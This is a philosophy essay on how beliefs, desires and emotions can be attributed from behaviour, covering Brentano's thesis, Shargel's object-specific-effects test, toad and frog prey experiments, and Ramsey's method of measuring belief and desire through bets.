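# Behavioural criteria for attributing beliefs, desires and other intentional states

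## What it means for a mental state to be about something

Before leaving for work, Jane looks at the sky and takes an umbrella. Anyone who knows her would explain this by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Her belief is about the weather, and her desire is about staying dry. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*, and they call mental states that have it *intentional states*. Beliefs, desires, fears, hopes and memories are the usual examples.

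Beliefs can't be seen, so people attribute them to one another based on what they do and say, usually without asking what justifies this. That question is harder to answer for a dog or a computer program. Anger raises a different difficulty, since one can doubt whether it is really about the person who provoked it. In *Emotions without objects*, the philosopher Daniel Shargel (2014) proposed a test: a state has an object, or something it is about, only if it influences thought and behaviour in ways specific to that object.

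### Object, content and direction of fit

The *object* of an intentional state is what the state is about, which may be a thing, a property, an event or a state of affairs. The *content* is how the state represents things, usually expressed by a clause beginning with "that", such as "that it will rain". A person can believe this content, taking it to be the case, or desire it, wanting it to be the case.

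Two beliefs can be about the same object but differ in content. In a standard example from the logician Gottlob Frege, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the ancient Greeks called a star they saw in the evening Hesperus and a star they saw in the morning Phosphorus, not knowing that both were the planet Venus. They believed that Hesperus rose in the evening and that Phosphorus did not. They therefore held conflicting beliefs about one planet, out of ignorance rather than irrationality. Kicking differs from believing in this respect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, if Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the French prime minister of 2001, whether or not he knew what job Jospin had.

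Knowing the object of a mental state is little help in predicting behaviour without also knowing its content. A Greek who wanted to look at Phosphorus, the morning star, would get up before dawn. If he did not know that Phosphorus and Hesperus, the evening star, are both Venus, he would not go outside on hearing that Hesperus was out.

Two mental states can have the same content and still differ in kind. Suppose Jane believes that it will rain, and her neighbour, a gardener, wants it to rain. Both states have the content that it will rain, but one is a belief and the other is a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in 1957 with a shopping list. A shopper uses the list to decide what to put in the basket. A detective who follows the shopper writes down what goes in, and may end up with an identical list. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper should change the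 basket, whereas the detective should change the list. Building on this in 1983, John Searle distinguished two *directions of fit*. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the facts. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit, because a desire represents how things are to be, which may not be how they are now.

If the day stays dry, Jane was wrong and ought to drop her belief, but the gardener made no mistake and can go on wanting rain while he fetches the hose. The world matched neither her belief nor his desire, so a mismatch alone does not distinguish the two states. They differ in what ought to change afterwards, and some philosophers build their whole account of intentional states on norms of this kind.

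"Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose". The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the picture behind it is of a mind aimed at an object as an archer aims at a target. An intention to catch the early train is an intentional state, but so is Jane's belief about the rain, which she never decided to have. At the start of *The nature of Intentional states* (1983), Searle conceded that the term was misleading and called the tradition behind it "something of a mess".

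### Brentano's thesis and objects that do not exist

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who revived the medieval notion of intentionality in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon has an object and that no physical phenomenon does, which would make aboutness the mark of the mental. Tim Crane, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), splits this thesis into two claims, that all mental states are about something and that only mental states are.

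Searle rejected Brentano's claim that all mental states are about something, because he thought that some forms of nervousness, elation and anxiety are about nothing in particular. Crane is more sympathetic to Brentano, and suggests that an anxious person is at least anxious about herself. He thinks even pains have some directedness. Two pains can feel exactly alike except that one seems to be in the right hand and the other in the left, and he takes this to be a difference in what they are directed on. But he grants that the nagging quality of a toothache is not about anything and seems essential to the pain.

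Books look like a counterexample to the claim that *only* mental states are about things, since a book about whales has no mind. The standard reply is that its sentences have only *derived* intentionality, which they get from the minds of writers and readers, whereas Jane's belief has *original* intentionality. Crane adds that if someone established that a computer had original intentionality, it would be natural to say that the computer had a mind.

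Brentano's thesis implies that anger has an object because anger is a mental state, so anyone who accepts it will see no point in running an experiment to test for one. Shargel, in a conference abstract, blamed Brentano's influence for part of the near-consensus that emotions have objects. The disputes over whether anxiety and toothache have objects are reason enough not to assume that every mental state has one.

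Brentano also left a puzzle about how a mental state can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed, but Ponce de León could search for the fountain of youth even though there was none. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano wrote that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, and he wondered whether aboutness was a relation at all or merely "quasi-relational". True beliefs that something does not exist make the puzzle harder, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out the problem as a dilemma. Someone may correctly believe that Pegasus does not exist. If the belief is about Pegasus, it seems that Pegasus must exist, which would make the belief false. If the belief is true, there is nothing for it to be about.

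Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, answered that some objects do not exist. The fountain of youth, for Meinong, really is a fountain whose waters give everlasting life, and existence is just one property that it lacks. Bertrand Russell found this intolerable, since it also lets in round squares. He treated most names as disguised descriptions, and he read "the F is G" as a claim with no name in it:

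∃x [Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx]

Russell takes "the F is G" to mean that there is exactly one F, and it is G. On this reading, a person who denies that Pegasus exists believes only that there is not exactly one winged horse, and that belief is not about any particular horse. Most analytic philosophers have sided with Russell in rejecting non-existent objects, but his analysis has the drawback of making "the ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" false, because no unique individual fits the description of Zeus.

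An observer can apply a behavioural test without settling this dispute. A man who wants to find the fountain of youth asks different questions and follows different rumours from a man who wants to find gold, whether or not the fountain exists. But the observer cannot treat aboutness as a link to some real thing that they could inspect.

### Three questions about aboutness

Philosophers ask at least three questions about a state like Jane's belief, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

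- What makes the state be about anything at all, when her heartbeat is not?
- What fixes *which* thing it is about: rain, say, and not the grey clouds she saw?
- What entitles somebody else to say that she has it?

Ruth Millikan's work addresses what makes a state be about something. She holds that a thing can represent only if it can misrepresent, and that it can misrepresent only if it has a biological function that it may fail to perform.

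Locke and Hume thought that ideas are images of their objects, but resemblance is too loose to determine an idea's object. A picture of a man walking up a hill could equally show him walking backwards down it, yet thinking of one is different from thinking of the other. Others held that descriptions in the thinker's mind determine what a thought is about. Hilary Putnam replied with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is a compound other than H2O. People on Earth and Twin Earth would describe what they call "water" in the same words but be thinking of different substances. Putnam and Saul Kripke concluded that a concept's causal history helps to fix what it is about.

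An observer cannot tell from any of this what to look for. Suppose a friend watches Jane glance at the clouds. He now knows what caused her belief, but not that it is about rain, since the same glance could have led to a belief about the light or the time of year. He learns more when she reaches for the umbrella. A behavioural test most directly answers the question of what an observer should look for, so Shargel declined to base his test on any theory of content, noting that the theorists show no sign of converging.

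### Evidence and definition

The word "criterion" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity has caused some problems. It can mean an *evidential criterion*, which is a sign that gives reason to attribute a state, or a *constitutive criterion*, which is what being in the state consists in. Wittgenstein illustrated the difference with angina. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus in a patient's blood meets the definition, while a sore throat is only a symptom that experience has shown to go along with the disease. Hertzberg observes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that people who ask "How does one know?" are typically asking for evidence, not for a constitutive criterion.

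Philosophers also sort criteria by their logical strength. A *necessary condition* must be met for a thing to be present. Biological function is a necessary condition of aboutness on Millikan's view, but it is not enough, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and is not about anything. A *sufficient condition* guarantees that the thing is present. Believing that it will rain is sufficient for being in an intentional state but not necessary, because wanting a cup of coffee is also an intentional state.

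Behaviour can be good evidence of a belief without being necessary or sufficient for it. Jane could believe it will rain and still leave the umbrella at home, or she could take it on a cloudless day to return it to a colleague. Her taking it is still a reason to think she expects rain. Putnam used anger to make the general point in *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language*. In his example, Jones shows every symptom of anger that anyone could reasonably expect, yet it seems to make sense to say that he may not really be angry. Saying so would make no sense if anger consisted of its symptoms.

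Criteria for intentional states fall into three families. A *behavioural* criterion is based on how a state affects its bearer's thought and conduct, and is most useful for deciding whether to attribute the state. A *phenomenological* criterion is based on what it is like to be in the state, and is most naturally used to explain what makes a state about anything at all. A *normative* criterion is based on what would make the state correct or mistaken, and is most useful for identifying what the state is about, since a belief that it will rain is true if it rains.

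### How a behavioural criterion differs from behaviourism

"Behaviourism" covers more than one doctrine. Methodological behaviourism is a rule for research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviourism describes it as the view that psychologists should study the behaviour of organisms and leave mental states out. John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto launched that programme. Analytical or logical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. *Behaviourism, analytic* (Braddon-Mitchell, 1998) gives the example that "Janet desires ice cream" means that, all else being equal, Janet tends to seek it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* reports that Carl Hempel treated "Paul has a toothache" as an abbreviation for facts such as that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and answers "I have a toothache" when someone asks what the matter is. Gilbert Ryle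 was less strict. He took a belief to be a tendency to do many different sorts of thing, and he compared explaining an act by its motive to explaining a broken glass by its brittleness.

Hempel and Ryle both hold that a mental state consists in behaviour or the disposition to it. Someone who uses behaviour as evidence need not accept that. She can hold that Jane's belief is distinct from her taking the umbrella and helps to cause it. Braddon-Mitchell thinks analytical behaviourism fails because it cannot account for this causal role. People suppose that Brad behaves jealously because he feels jealous. If his jealousy just is the tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause the tendency, because nothing causes itself.

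Interpretationists and representationalists can both treat behaviour as evidence of intentional states. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways well explained by attributing them, while representationalists take beliefs and desires to be inner states that carry content and cause behaviour. Using behaviour as evidence does not rule out using effects on thought as well. Shargel allows that a state's effect on other mental states would be reason enough to credit it with an object, even if nobody could observe the effect, though he expects such effects to show in behaviour at least some of the time.

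The famous counterexamples to behaviourism are therefore less damaging here. A completely paralysed person can want to move and despair of moving. Her desire cannot affect her behaviour, but it still shapes what she thinks about. Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who for reasons of honour suppress every sign of pain, including all talk of it. *Some objections to behaviorism* reproduces a passage in which one of them thinks that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family. The pain affects him in many ways, but an outsider could not detect them. The case therefore does show that there is a limit to what we can learn from behaviour, and someone who sees no sign of a state should be slow to conclude that it is absent. The opposite case, a perfect actor who feels no pain, refutes the view that pain is the same thing as pain behaviour,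 but for those who don't hold that view it shows only that evidence can mislead.

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm argued against the behaviourist programme by examining how we report beliefs. Replacing a name in a belief report with another name for the same thing can make a true report false. For example, someone can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus. Chisholm argued that descriptions of behaviour could not reproduce this feature, and so could not replace talk of belief. The evidential criterion does not require such a replacement, because an observer can infer what Jane believes from what she does without thinking that a description of her behaviour translates a report of her belief.

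Chisholm and Peter Geach both made a further argument that is harder to dismiss. Believing that it might rain disposes Jane to carry an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry disposes her to carry one only if she believes that it might rain. No pattern of behaviour belongs to the belief alone, so any behavioural definition of it has to mention a desire, and the definition of that desire has to mention a belief. This circularity defeated attempts to define mental states one at a time. A related problem remains for those who only want evidence of mental states, because Jane's umbrella is a sign of what she believes only to an observer who already has some idea of what she wants.

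## Object-specific effects as a test for intentional states

If we know only that Jane believes something, we can't predict what she will do. If we learn that she believes it will rain, we can expect her to take the umbrella. Likewise, knowing that Fred wants something is no use unless we also know what he wants, such as a cup of coffee. In 1987, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued on these grounds that mental states have objects. Shargel turned this argument into a test and applied it to emotions.

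### The criterion and its two uses

According to Shargel, an emotion that has a particular object will influence behaviour in ways particular to that object, and an emotion that influences behaviour in the same way for all objects, or for all objects of the same type, has no particular object. These two statements are logically equivalent, and they make object-specific influence a necessary condition of having a particular object. An observer who finds no such influence therefore has evidence against a particular object. Shargel adds separately that any object-specific effect is evidence that a mental state has an object.

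The test follows from Fodor's point that we can predict behaviour from a belief only by saying what the belief is about. Beliefs about different things must therefore affect behaviour differently. If emotions have objects in the same sense, then predicting what an angry person will do should require knowing whom she is angry with. If the prediction is the same whomever we name, then naming someone adds nothing, and we have no basis for doing it.

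This is a good argument that we would have no reason to attribute an object, but a weaker one that there is no object, because the anger might be about someone without this affecting what the angry person does. Shargel words his criterion as if it showed that there is no object. He also argues from natural selection that we should expect aboutness to affect behaviour. But he concedes that it is hard to prove that an effect does not exist, and that his opponents may go on believing in effects he has not found.

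Which effects count as "specific" depends on the proposed object. In one of Shargel's examples, Will is afraid of a bear. If the object of his fear is that particular bear, the fear should change his responses to it more than his responses to other bears. If the object is the bear's fierceness, his responses should depend on how fierce he takes it to be. If he fears that the bear will harm him, he should relax on learning that it is behind a strong fence, even though it is just as fierce.

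A state that fails the test for a specific object can still pass it for a more general one. If Will's fear affected his responses to all dangerous things equally, it would not be about the bear, but it might still be about danger. Shargel leaves open whether emotions are about general features like danger or about nothing at all.

### Why a cause is not enough

Sam believes there is a pen on her desk because she saw it, but Shargel thinks that seeing it is not enough for her belief to be about the pen. The belief also plays a special role in what she thinks and does about pens. When she has to sign a contract, she goes to the desk, and when she needs a pencil, she looks elsewhere. If the belief led her to the desk just as readily when she needed a pencil, we would have no basis for saying she believes there is a pen there, rather than a writing implement of some kind.

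Many states have a definite cause but no object. Sam's headache may come from a particular bottle of wine, but it makes her avoid bright lights and loud people, and it is not about the wine. Other states have an object that is not their most obvious cause. If Sam had learned about the pen from a colleague's note, the note would have caused a belief about the pen, not about the note. Even when she sees the pen herself, the light that reaches her eye is also a cause of her belief.

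Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes a similar point about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. He imagines a case in which clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the monkeys' eagle calls. He thinks the calls would still mean "eagle", because the monkeys respond to them by looking up, which benefits them only when there is an eagle. Papineau is concerned with the biological purpose of the response, which Shargel's test does not mention, but both look at a state's effects rather than its causes.

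Shargel describes his starting point as a datum that any viable theory of intentionality must accommodate. Sam's belief about a pen leads her to the desk when she needs one, whatever makes it a belief about a pen, and a theory that implied otherwise would be wrong about beliefs. His test therefore does not need a theory of content. But the datum explains very little, because it leaves open what gives the belief this influence.

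Nearly everyone accepts the datum that beliefs and desires *usually* have object-specific effects, but the criterion goes further and requires them of every state with an object. Philosophers who base aboutness on consciousness or on norms can reject that requirement. Shargel's fallback is that, whichever criterion one prefers, it would be surprising to discover that emotions differ from beliefs and desires in this respect.

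### Measuring object-specific influence

Shargel gives no formula, but his criterion translates easily into one. In another of his examples, Susan has a heated argument with Janet and then meets Sue, who makes a mildly obnoxious remark. To find out whether Susan's anger has an influence specific to Janet, we can take the change that the anger makes to her treatment of Janet and subtract the change that it makes to her treatment of Sue:

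D = [R₁(o) − R₀(o)] − [R₁(c) − R₀(c)]

Here o is the supposed object (Janet) and c is a comparison object of the same kind (Sue). R₀ is the response without the state and R₁ is the response with it. The table gives invented ratings of Susan's hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Case | Janet, before → after | Sue, before → after | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger affects both equally | 2 → 5 | 2 → 5 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
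| Anger affects mainly Janet | 2 → 5 | 2 → 2.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Susan already disliked Janet | 4 → 7 | 2 → 5 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

When D is 0, the anger has only a general influence, at least on this measure. When D is 2.5, most of its influence is specific to Janet. The last row shows why we need the ratings from before the argument. Susan ends up more hostile to Janet than to Sue, but she was already more hostile to Janet beforehand, and the anger increased her hostility to both by the same amount.

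The choice of comparison matters. If Sue is charming and Janet keeps being rude, a high D may show only that Susan responds to rudeness, so Janet and Sue need to be about equally provoking. The choice of response also matters. If Janet is Susan's boss, Susan might stay quiet with Janet and snap at Sue, which would give a negative D even though Susan lies awake all night composing replies to Janet.

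D also measures the effect of the anger only if nothing else changed at the same time. The argument probably left Susan with a new belief, that Janet insulted her, and this belief alone could produce a high D. Shargel and his critics mainly disagree about whether emotions have object-specific effects beyond those of the beliefs and desires that come with them.

In an experiment with frogs, the effect of meeting one kind of insect spread to another kind. *Bombardiers and assassins* reports that researchers offered frogs assassin bugs, which defend themselves by stabbing, and bombardier beetles, which defend themselves by spraying. Of 20 frogs that met a beetle first, 15 (75%) attacked it, but of 23 that had already met an assassin bug, only 5 (21.7%) attacked a beetle. Likewise, 91.3% of frogs attacked an assassin bug when they met it first, but only 40% did so after meeting a beetle.

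Experience with an assassin bug cut these frogs' attacks on beetles by about 53 percentage points, so it did not make them wary of assassin bugs alone. Calculating D also requires knowing how readily the same frogs would attack a second assassin bug. If those attacks fell by a similar amount, D would be close to 0, and the frogs would be wary of some broader class that includes both insects. Testing them with a harmless insect that looked like neither would then distinguish wariness from a loss of appetite.

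### Beliefs that make no visible difference

A retired teacher believes that her house once belonged to a man called Hale. She has never mentioned this, and it has never affected anything she did. Her belief is plainly about her house and its former owner, but if a belief had to influence behaviour to have an object, hers would seem, absurdly, to have none.

The natural reply is that the influence can be dispositional, meaning that the belief would make a difference in the right circumstances even if they never arise. Sugar is likewise soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. If a neighbour asked the teacher who used to live there, she would say "Hale", and if she found an old letter to a Mr Hale under the floorboards, she would not be puzzled. If she had believed that the owner was called Hart, she would have given a different answer, and the letter would have puzzled her.

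Complete paralysis is a harder case, because it is rather strained to talk about what a man would do if he could move when he never will. The test must then rely on how a belief affects his other thoughts. If he believes his sister has come into the room, he expects to hear her voice and hopes she will stay, which he would not do if he believed it was the nurse.

Shargel counts effects on thought, but he expects them to show in behaviour at least sometimes, and in the paralysed man they never do. Shargel's expectation is therefore more plausible about a kind of belief than about each person who holds one. Believing that their sister has come in affects what most people do, which gives us a reason to think that the same belief affects the paralysed man's thoughts.

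These replies save the criterion, but they make it harder to use to show that a state lacks a particular object. If merely possible effects and private effects count, an observer who sees no object-specific influence can't conclude that there is none without first creating a situation in which it would show. For Susan, that means letting her meet both Janet and Sue while she is still angry, and giving her the same opportunity to be rude to each.

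### Immune memory

The immune system shows that object-specific influence is not sufficient for belief either. After a person recovers from chickenpox, her body keeps memory cells that respond to particular molecular features of the virus, called antigens. If she is exposed to the virus again, these cells produce a faster and stronger response, but they do not speed up her response to measles. D is therefore large with chickenpox as the object and measles as the comparison, yet nobody thinks that memory cells have beliefs about chickenpox.

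Shargel could fairly reply that he treats specific effects as evidence that a *mental* state has an object, and immune memory is not a mental state. This reply works for anger, which everyone agrees is mental, but it doesn't help with simple organisms, where the question is whether they have mental states at all.

Theories of representation face the same difficulty. In *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, de Souza Filho discusses the complaint that some of them are too liberal. Paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, swim away from light. Natural selection favoured this behaviour, and the direction they swim depends on where the light is, so a simple theory based on biological function implies that a paramecium represents the light. Critics have argued that by similar reasoning saliva would represent food.

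De Souza Filho thinks we should call a state a representation only if doing so explains something that a description of causes and effects leaves unexplained. He thinks that representations explain success, as when an animal escapes because it correctly represented a predator. But he admits that this condition counts too many states as representations, so he also requires what he calls a constancy mechanism. The animal must be able to produce the same state in response to the same external thing, even when the stimuli reaching its senses vary. For example, a person who watches a friend walk away does not see him shrink, although his image on her retina shrinks. Immune memory seems to lack a comparable mechanism, because a memory cell responds to molecules that fit its receptor and does not have to identify an object from varying signals.

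For belief in particular, at least three further features are worth looking for.

- **Sensitivity to other states.** Sam's belief about the pen sends her to the desk if she wants to sign something, but not if she also believes that the pen is dry. What memory cells do about the chickenpox virus does not depend in this way on what the person wants or believes.
- **Response to absent objects.** Sam can plan to use the pen while she is on the train. Memory cells mount their response when the antigen turns up.
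- **Possible error.** Sam's belief is false if someone has taken the pen.

Possible error is the least useful of these for excluding immune memory. When the immune system of someone with hay fever reacts to pollen as if it were a parasite, it is natural to call this a mistake, and a philosopher who explains error by biological function may well mean that literally. Sensitivity to other states better distinguishes immune memory from belief, but it is a demanding requirement that frogs may not meet. Papineau cites research suggesting that frogs have no integrated system in which belief-like states serve desires. Separate channels of visual information guide how a frog catches prey, avoids obstacles and jumps away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

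### Flies, pellets and cardboard stripes

Frogs are the standard example in disputes about how precisely behaviour can determine what a state is about. A frog will snap at a passing fly or at a small pellet tossed past it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, wrote that a frog leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat.

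If we measure only snapping, frogs respond to flies and pellets in the same way. By Shargel's reasoning about the pen, we then have no basis for saying that the frog's state is about flies rather than small moving things in general. But we should consider the frog's other behaviour before drawing that conclusion. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) note that frogs, like most vertebrates, adjust their feeding behaviour to the type of prey. Frogs also differed in what they did after they attacked assassin bugs. Of the 23 frogs, 2 ignored the bug, 12 broke off the attack as soon as their tongues touched it, 4 spat it out and 5 swallowed it.

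Toads allow a more exact test. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, describe an experiment in which black stripes moved across a white background, 70 mm from a toad's eyes. The stripes were 2.5 mm wide and 2.5, 5, 10, 20 or 25 mm long. Each moved either lengthwise, like a crawling worm, or crosswise, like an upright worm sliding sideways. The experimenters counted how many times per minute each of 20 toads turned towards the stripe.

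The toads preferred stripes that moved lengthwise. When the stripes moved crosswise, the toads turned towards them less and less as the length increased. Since the experimenters used the same sizes in both orientations, the toads cannot have been responding just to small dark moving things. To express the preference as a number, Ewert and colleagues used a formula of their own, in which R_W is the average response to a lengthwise stripe and R_A is the average response to the same stripe moving crosswise:

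(R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

If a toad turned 30 times towards the lengthwise stripe and 10 times towards the crosswise one (invented numbers), the result would be 20/40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no preference, and a value of 1 means the toad never turned towards the crosswise stripe. This formula measures something slightly different from D. We hold Susan's anger fixed and vary the person she meets, but the stripe itself sets off the toad's state whose object is in question, so the experimenters could only vary the stripe and see what the toad did.

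Further experiments showed that toads respond to a stripe's orientation relative to its movement, rather than simply to horizontal stripes. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that a horizontal stripe counts as worm-like only when it moves horizontally. When it moves vertically, toads treat it like other crosswise stripes. Toads also respond to an object's real size and not just the size of its image, which is the sort of constancy that de Souza Filho requires.

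None of this shows that the toad's state is about worms. Ewert says that the stimulus marks out a category that includes beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. The category's boundary shifts with the toad's motivation, and prey-catching is harder to trigger during the mating season. When Ewert's group destroyed a part of the thalamus that normally inhibits the toad's prey-selective cells, the toad no longer distinguished lengthwise from crosswise stripes. Results from toads also don't fully apply to frogs, since Ewert found the preference for lengthwise stripes strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs.

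An observer can also miss a distinction by measuring the wrong response. *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)* (Wang and Ewert, 1992) discusses eight worm-like shapes of equal length and height that at first attracted toads about equally well. The experimenters showed a toad one shape repeatedly until it turned fewer than three times in a minute, which usually took 40 to 60 minutes, and then switched to another. If the toad started turning again, it could tell the two apart.

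The order in which the toads saw the shapes mattered. Ten toads got used to a white triangle that pointed left, and none of them responded when its mirror image replaced it. Another ten saw the triangles in the opposite order, and their responses rose significantly after the switch. Someone who tried only the first order would have concluded that toads cannot tell the two triangles apart.

This probably doesn't mean that the toad's prey-catching state is about triangles pointing left. An animal can detect a difference that plays no part in a given state, just as Sam can see that her pen is blue even though its colour doesn't matter to her search for something to sign with. Wang and Ewert propose that separate brain systems make these fine discriminations and determine what counts as prey. The test therefore has to concern the influence of one particular state, not everything the animal can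 discriminate.

### Which contents behaviour can separate

Behaviour can separate two proposed contents of a state when some situation would fit one but not the other, and the state would cause the subject to respond differently in that situation. For example, behaviour can separate "horizontal stripe" from "stripe moving lengthwise" in toads, because a horizontal stripe can move vertically and toads respond differently when it does.

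Behaviour can sometimes distinguish between two contents even when they concern the same object. Lex Luthor, the villain of the Superman stories, is afraid of Superman but not of the reporter Clark Kent, because he does not know that they are the same man. The philosopher Graeme Forbes uses this example to show that the choice of name matters in reports of fear just as it does in reports of belief. Suppose Luthor hears a rumour that Superman is in town. He becomes much readier to run from a man in a cape, but no readier to run from the man with glasses at the next desk. D is therefore high when we put Superman into the formula as the object and Kent as the comparison.

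But Superman and Kent are the same man, so an influence specific to him would appear however he was dressed. Here the test has detected a difference in content. An observer who described the world only by who was in the room would find Luthor's behaviour baffling. Shargel accepts that Luthor's standing *tendency* to become afraid depends on how he represents the man, but denies that the fear has an object once it starts.

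Behaviour is less help in determining what the frog's state represents. Papineau considers several candidates: a flying insect, a small black moving thing, something to fill the stomach, or a source of nutrients. In a normal pond these nearly always occur together. A pellet is small, black and moving but not nutritious, and the frog still snaps at it. The snap fits either interpretation, that the state is about small black moving things and the frog was right, or that it is about insects and the frog made a mistake.

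A similar ambiguity appears in Ewert's work. When a black stripe moves lengthwise across a white background, toads snap at its front end. When a white stripe moves across a black background, they snap at the back end and usually miss. Ewert points out that the same trigger, a change from light to dark as the stripe moves, produces the snap in both cases. Snapping behind the white stripe is an error if the toad's state is about prey, but not if it is about edges where the light dims.

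Papineau decides in favour of "flying insect" because catching insects is the job specific to the frog's prey-catching system, whereas filling the stomach and absorbing nutrients also depend on other systems. In 2003 he had argued that the content was indeterminate. Karen Neander, from whom he takes the idea of a function specific to one part of an animal, concluded that the state represents a small, black thing. Their dispute is about biological function, not about anything that frogs do. Fodor doubts that even natural selection can distinguish between properties that always occur together.

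A wider range of behaviour would narrow down what a state could represent. Papineau discusses the kimu, an imaginary species invented by Paul Pietroski. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise and escape the snorf. The state that sends them uphill could represent redness or safety from the snorf. If it never does anything else, Papineau sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents safety. But if the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, it would be better to say that it represents redness, because redness, unlike the absence of snorf, matters to all of these activities.

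People have a far wider range of responses than frogs, so we can tell apart contents that we could not tell apart with any arrangement of flies and pellets. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, so we can't use an object to distinguish the thought that a figure has three sides from the thought that it has three angles. But a child who has learned to count sides and has not yet learned what an angle is can say how many sides the figure has but not how many angles.

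## How beliefs and desires are inferred together from behaviour

Jane may take an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry, or because she believes that it will be sunny and wants some shade. She may also believe that there is a burglar in the hall and want something to hit him with. Her behaviour alone does not show which belief and desire she has. Chisholm and Geach argued that this problem arises for every act, because whatever belief we attribute to a person, some desire would make it a reason for the act.

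In *How to read minds in behavior*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) gives the example of an animal that screams at an eagle. An observer could claim that the animal wants to eat the eagle and thinks screaming will make it fall dead. This explanation is absurd, but it fits the scream, and Bennett wants a principled reason for rejecting it. Without one, the observer could attribute any belief to the animal by adjusting the desire to match.

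### Changing one state at a time

The table shows what Jane would do with each combination of belief and desire.

| | Wants to stay dry | Wants shade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes it will rain | takes the umbrella | leaves it |
| Believes it will be sunny | leaves it | takes the umbrella |

A woman who takes an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want shade. To find out which, a friend can try to change her belief without changing her desire by showing her a forecast of sunshine. She will then put the umbrella back if she wanted to stay dry, but still take it if she wanted shade.

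An observer can also look for a day when Jane's desire is different but her belief is the same. When Jane goes running in old clothes, she doesn't mind getting wet. Suppose she then leaves her umbrella at home, under the same grey sky that makes her take it to work. She presumably expects the same weather on both days, so the difference in her behaviour comes from what she wants.

All this assumes that the forecast did not also change Jane's desires, and that running does not change her view of the weather. Bennett gives two reasons why an observer can usually make such assumptions. We can connect an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, given what its senses can pick up. Its basic desires also stay fairly constant, except when its condition changes in ways we can find out about, as when it has gorged itself and stops wanting food. An animal whose desires changed rapidly and without any outward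 sign would be unpredictable, and he thinks evolution has left no such animals.

These constraints help us interpret the animal's behaviour towards the eagle. If the animal wanted to eat the eagle an hour ago, it probably still wants to eat eagles, so it should show some interest in a dead one. It has also had plenty of chances to notice that screaming at eagles doesn't kill them.

### Ramsey's bets

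An ordinary bet can reflect either a strong belief or a strong desire. If Jane stakes £10 on rain, she may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but badly want the winnings. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure the strength of both beliefs and desires from a person's choices.

Ramsey's solution, slightly simplified, starts with something that Jane doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. We offer her two bets. One gives her a weekend away only if the coin lands heads, and the other gives her the same weekend only if it lands tails. If she wants the weekend but has no preference between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can infer this without knowing how *much* she wants the weekend.

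We can now use the coin to measure her desires. We set the value of getting nothing at 0 and the value of the weekend at 100. If she is indifferent between a concert ticket and a coin toss for the weekend or nothing, the ticket is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between dinner at a restaurant and a coin toss for the weekend or the ticket, dinner is worth 75.

Finally, we offer her the weekend if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and look for a certain prize that she likes exactly as much as this bet. Her degree of belief in rain is

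p = [u(certain prize) − u(prize if dry)] / [u(prize if rain) − u(prize if dry)]

where u is the value of a prize to her. If the certain prize is dinner, p = (75 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.75. Suppose that after a new forecast she values the same bet no more than a prize worth 25. As long as she still ranks the prizes as before, her degree of belief has fallen to 0.25.

The method assumes that Jane chooses whatever has the highest expected value to her. We can partly check this, because the numbers also predict choices we did not use to calculate them. For example, she should like the concert ticket exactly as much as a coin toss between dinner and a prize worth 25. If she doesn't, these values don't explain her choices.

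The simple version also assumes that the weather makes no difference to the prize's value. If the weekend away is a camping trip, it is worth less to her in the rain, so we would underestimate how likely she thinks rain is. Ramsey avoided this by treating the weather as part of the prize, so that a wet weekend and a dry one have separate values.

### Nine links or six

Instead of attributing beliefs and desires, we could list which situations lead to which acts, in the spirit of Watson's behaviourism. According to *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence*, psychologists gave up the strict version of that programme when experiments produced responses that nothing in the immediate surroundings seemed to explain. They added "intervening variables", which come between the stimulus and the response.

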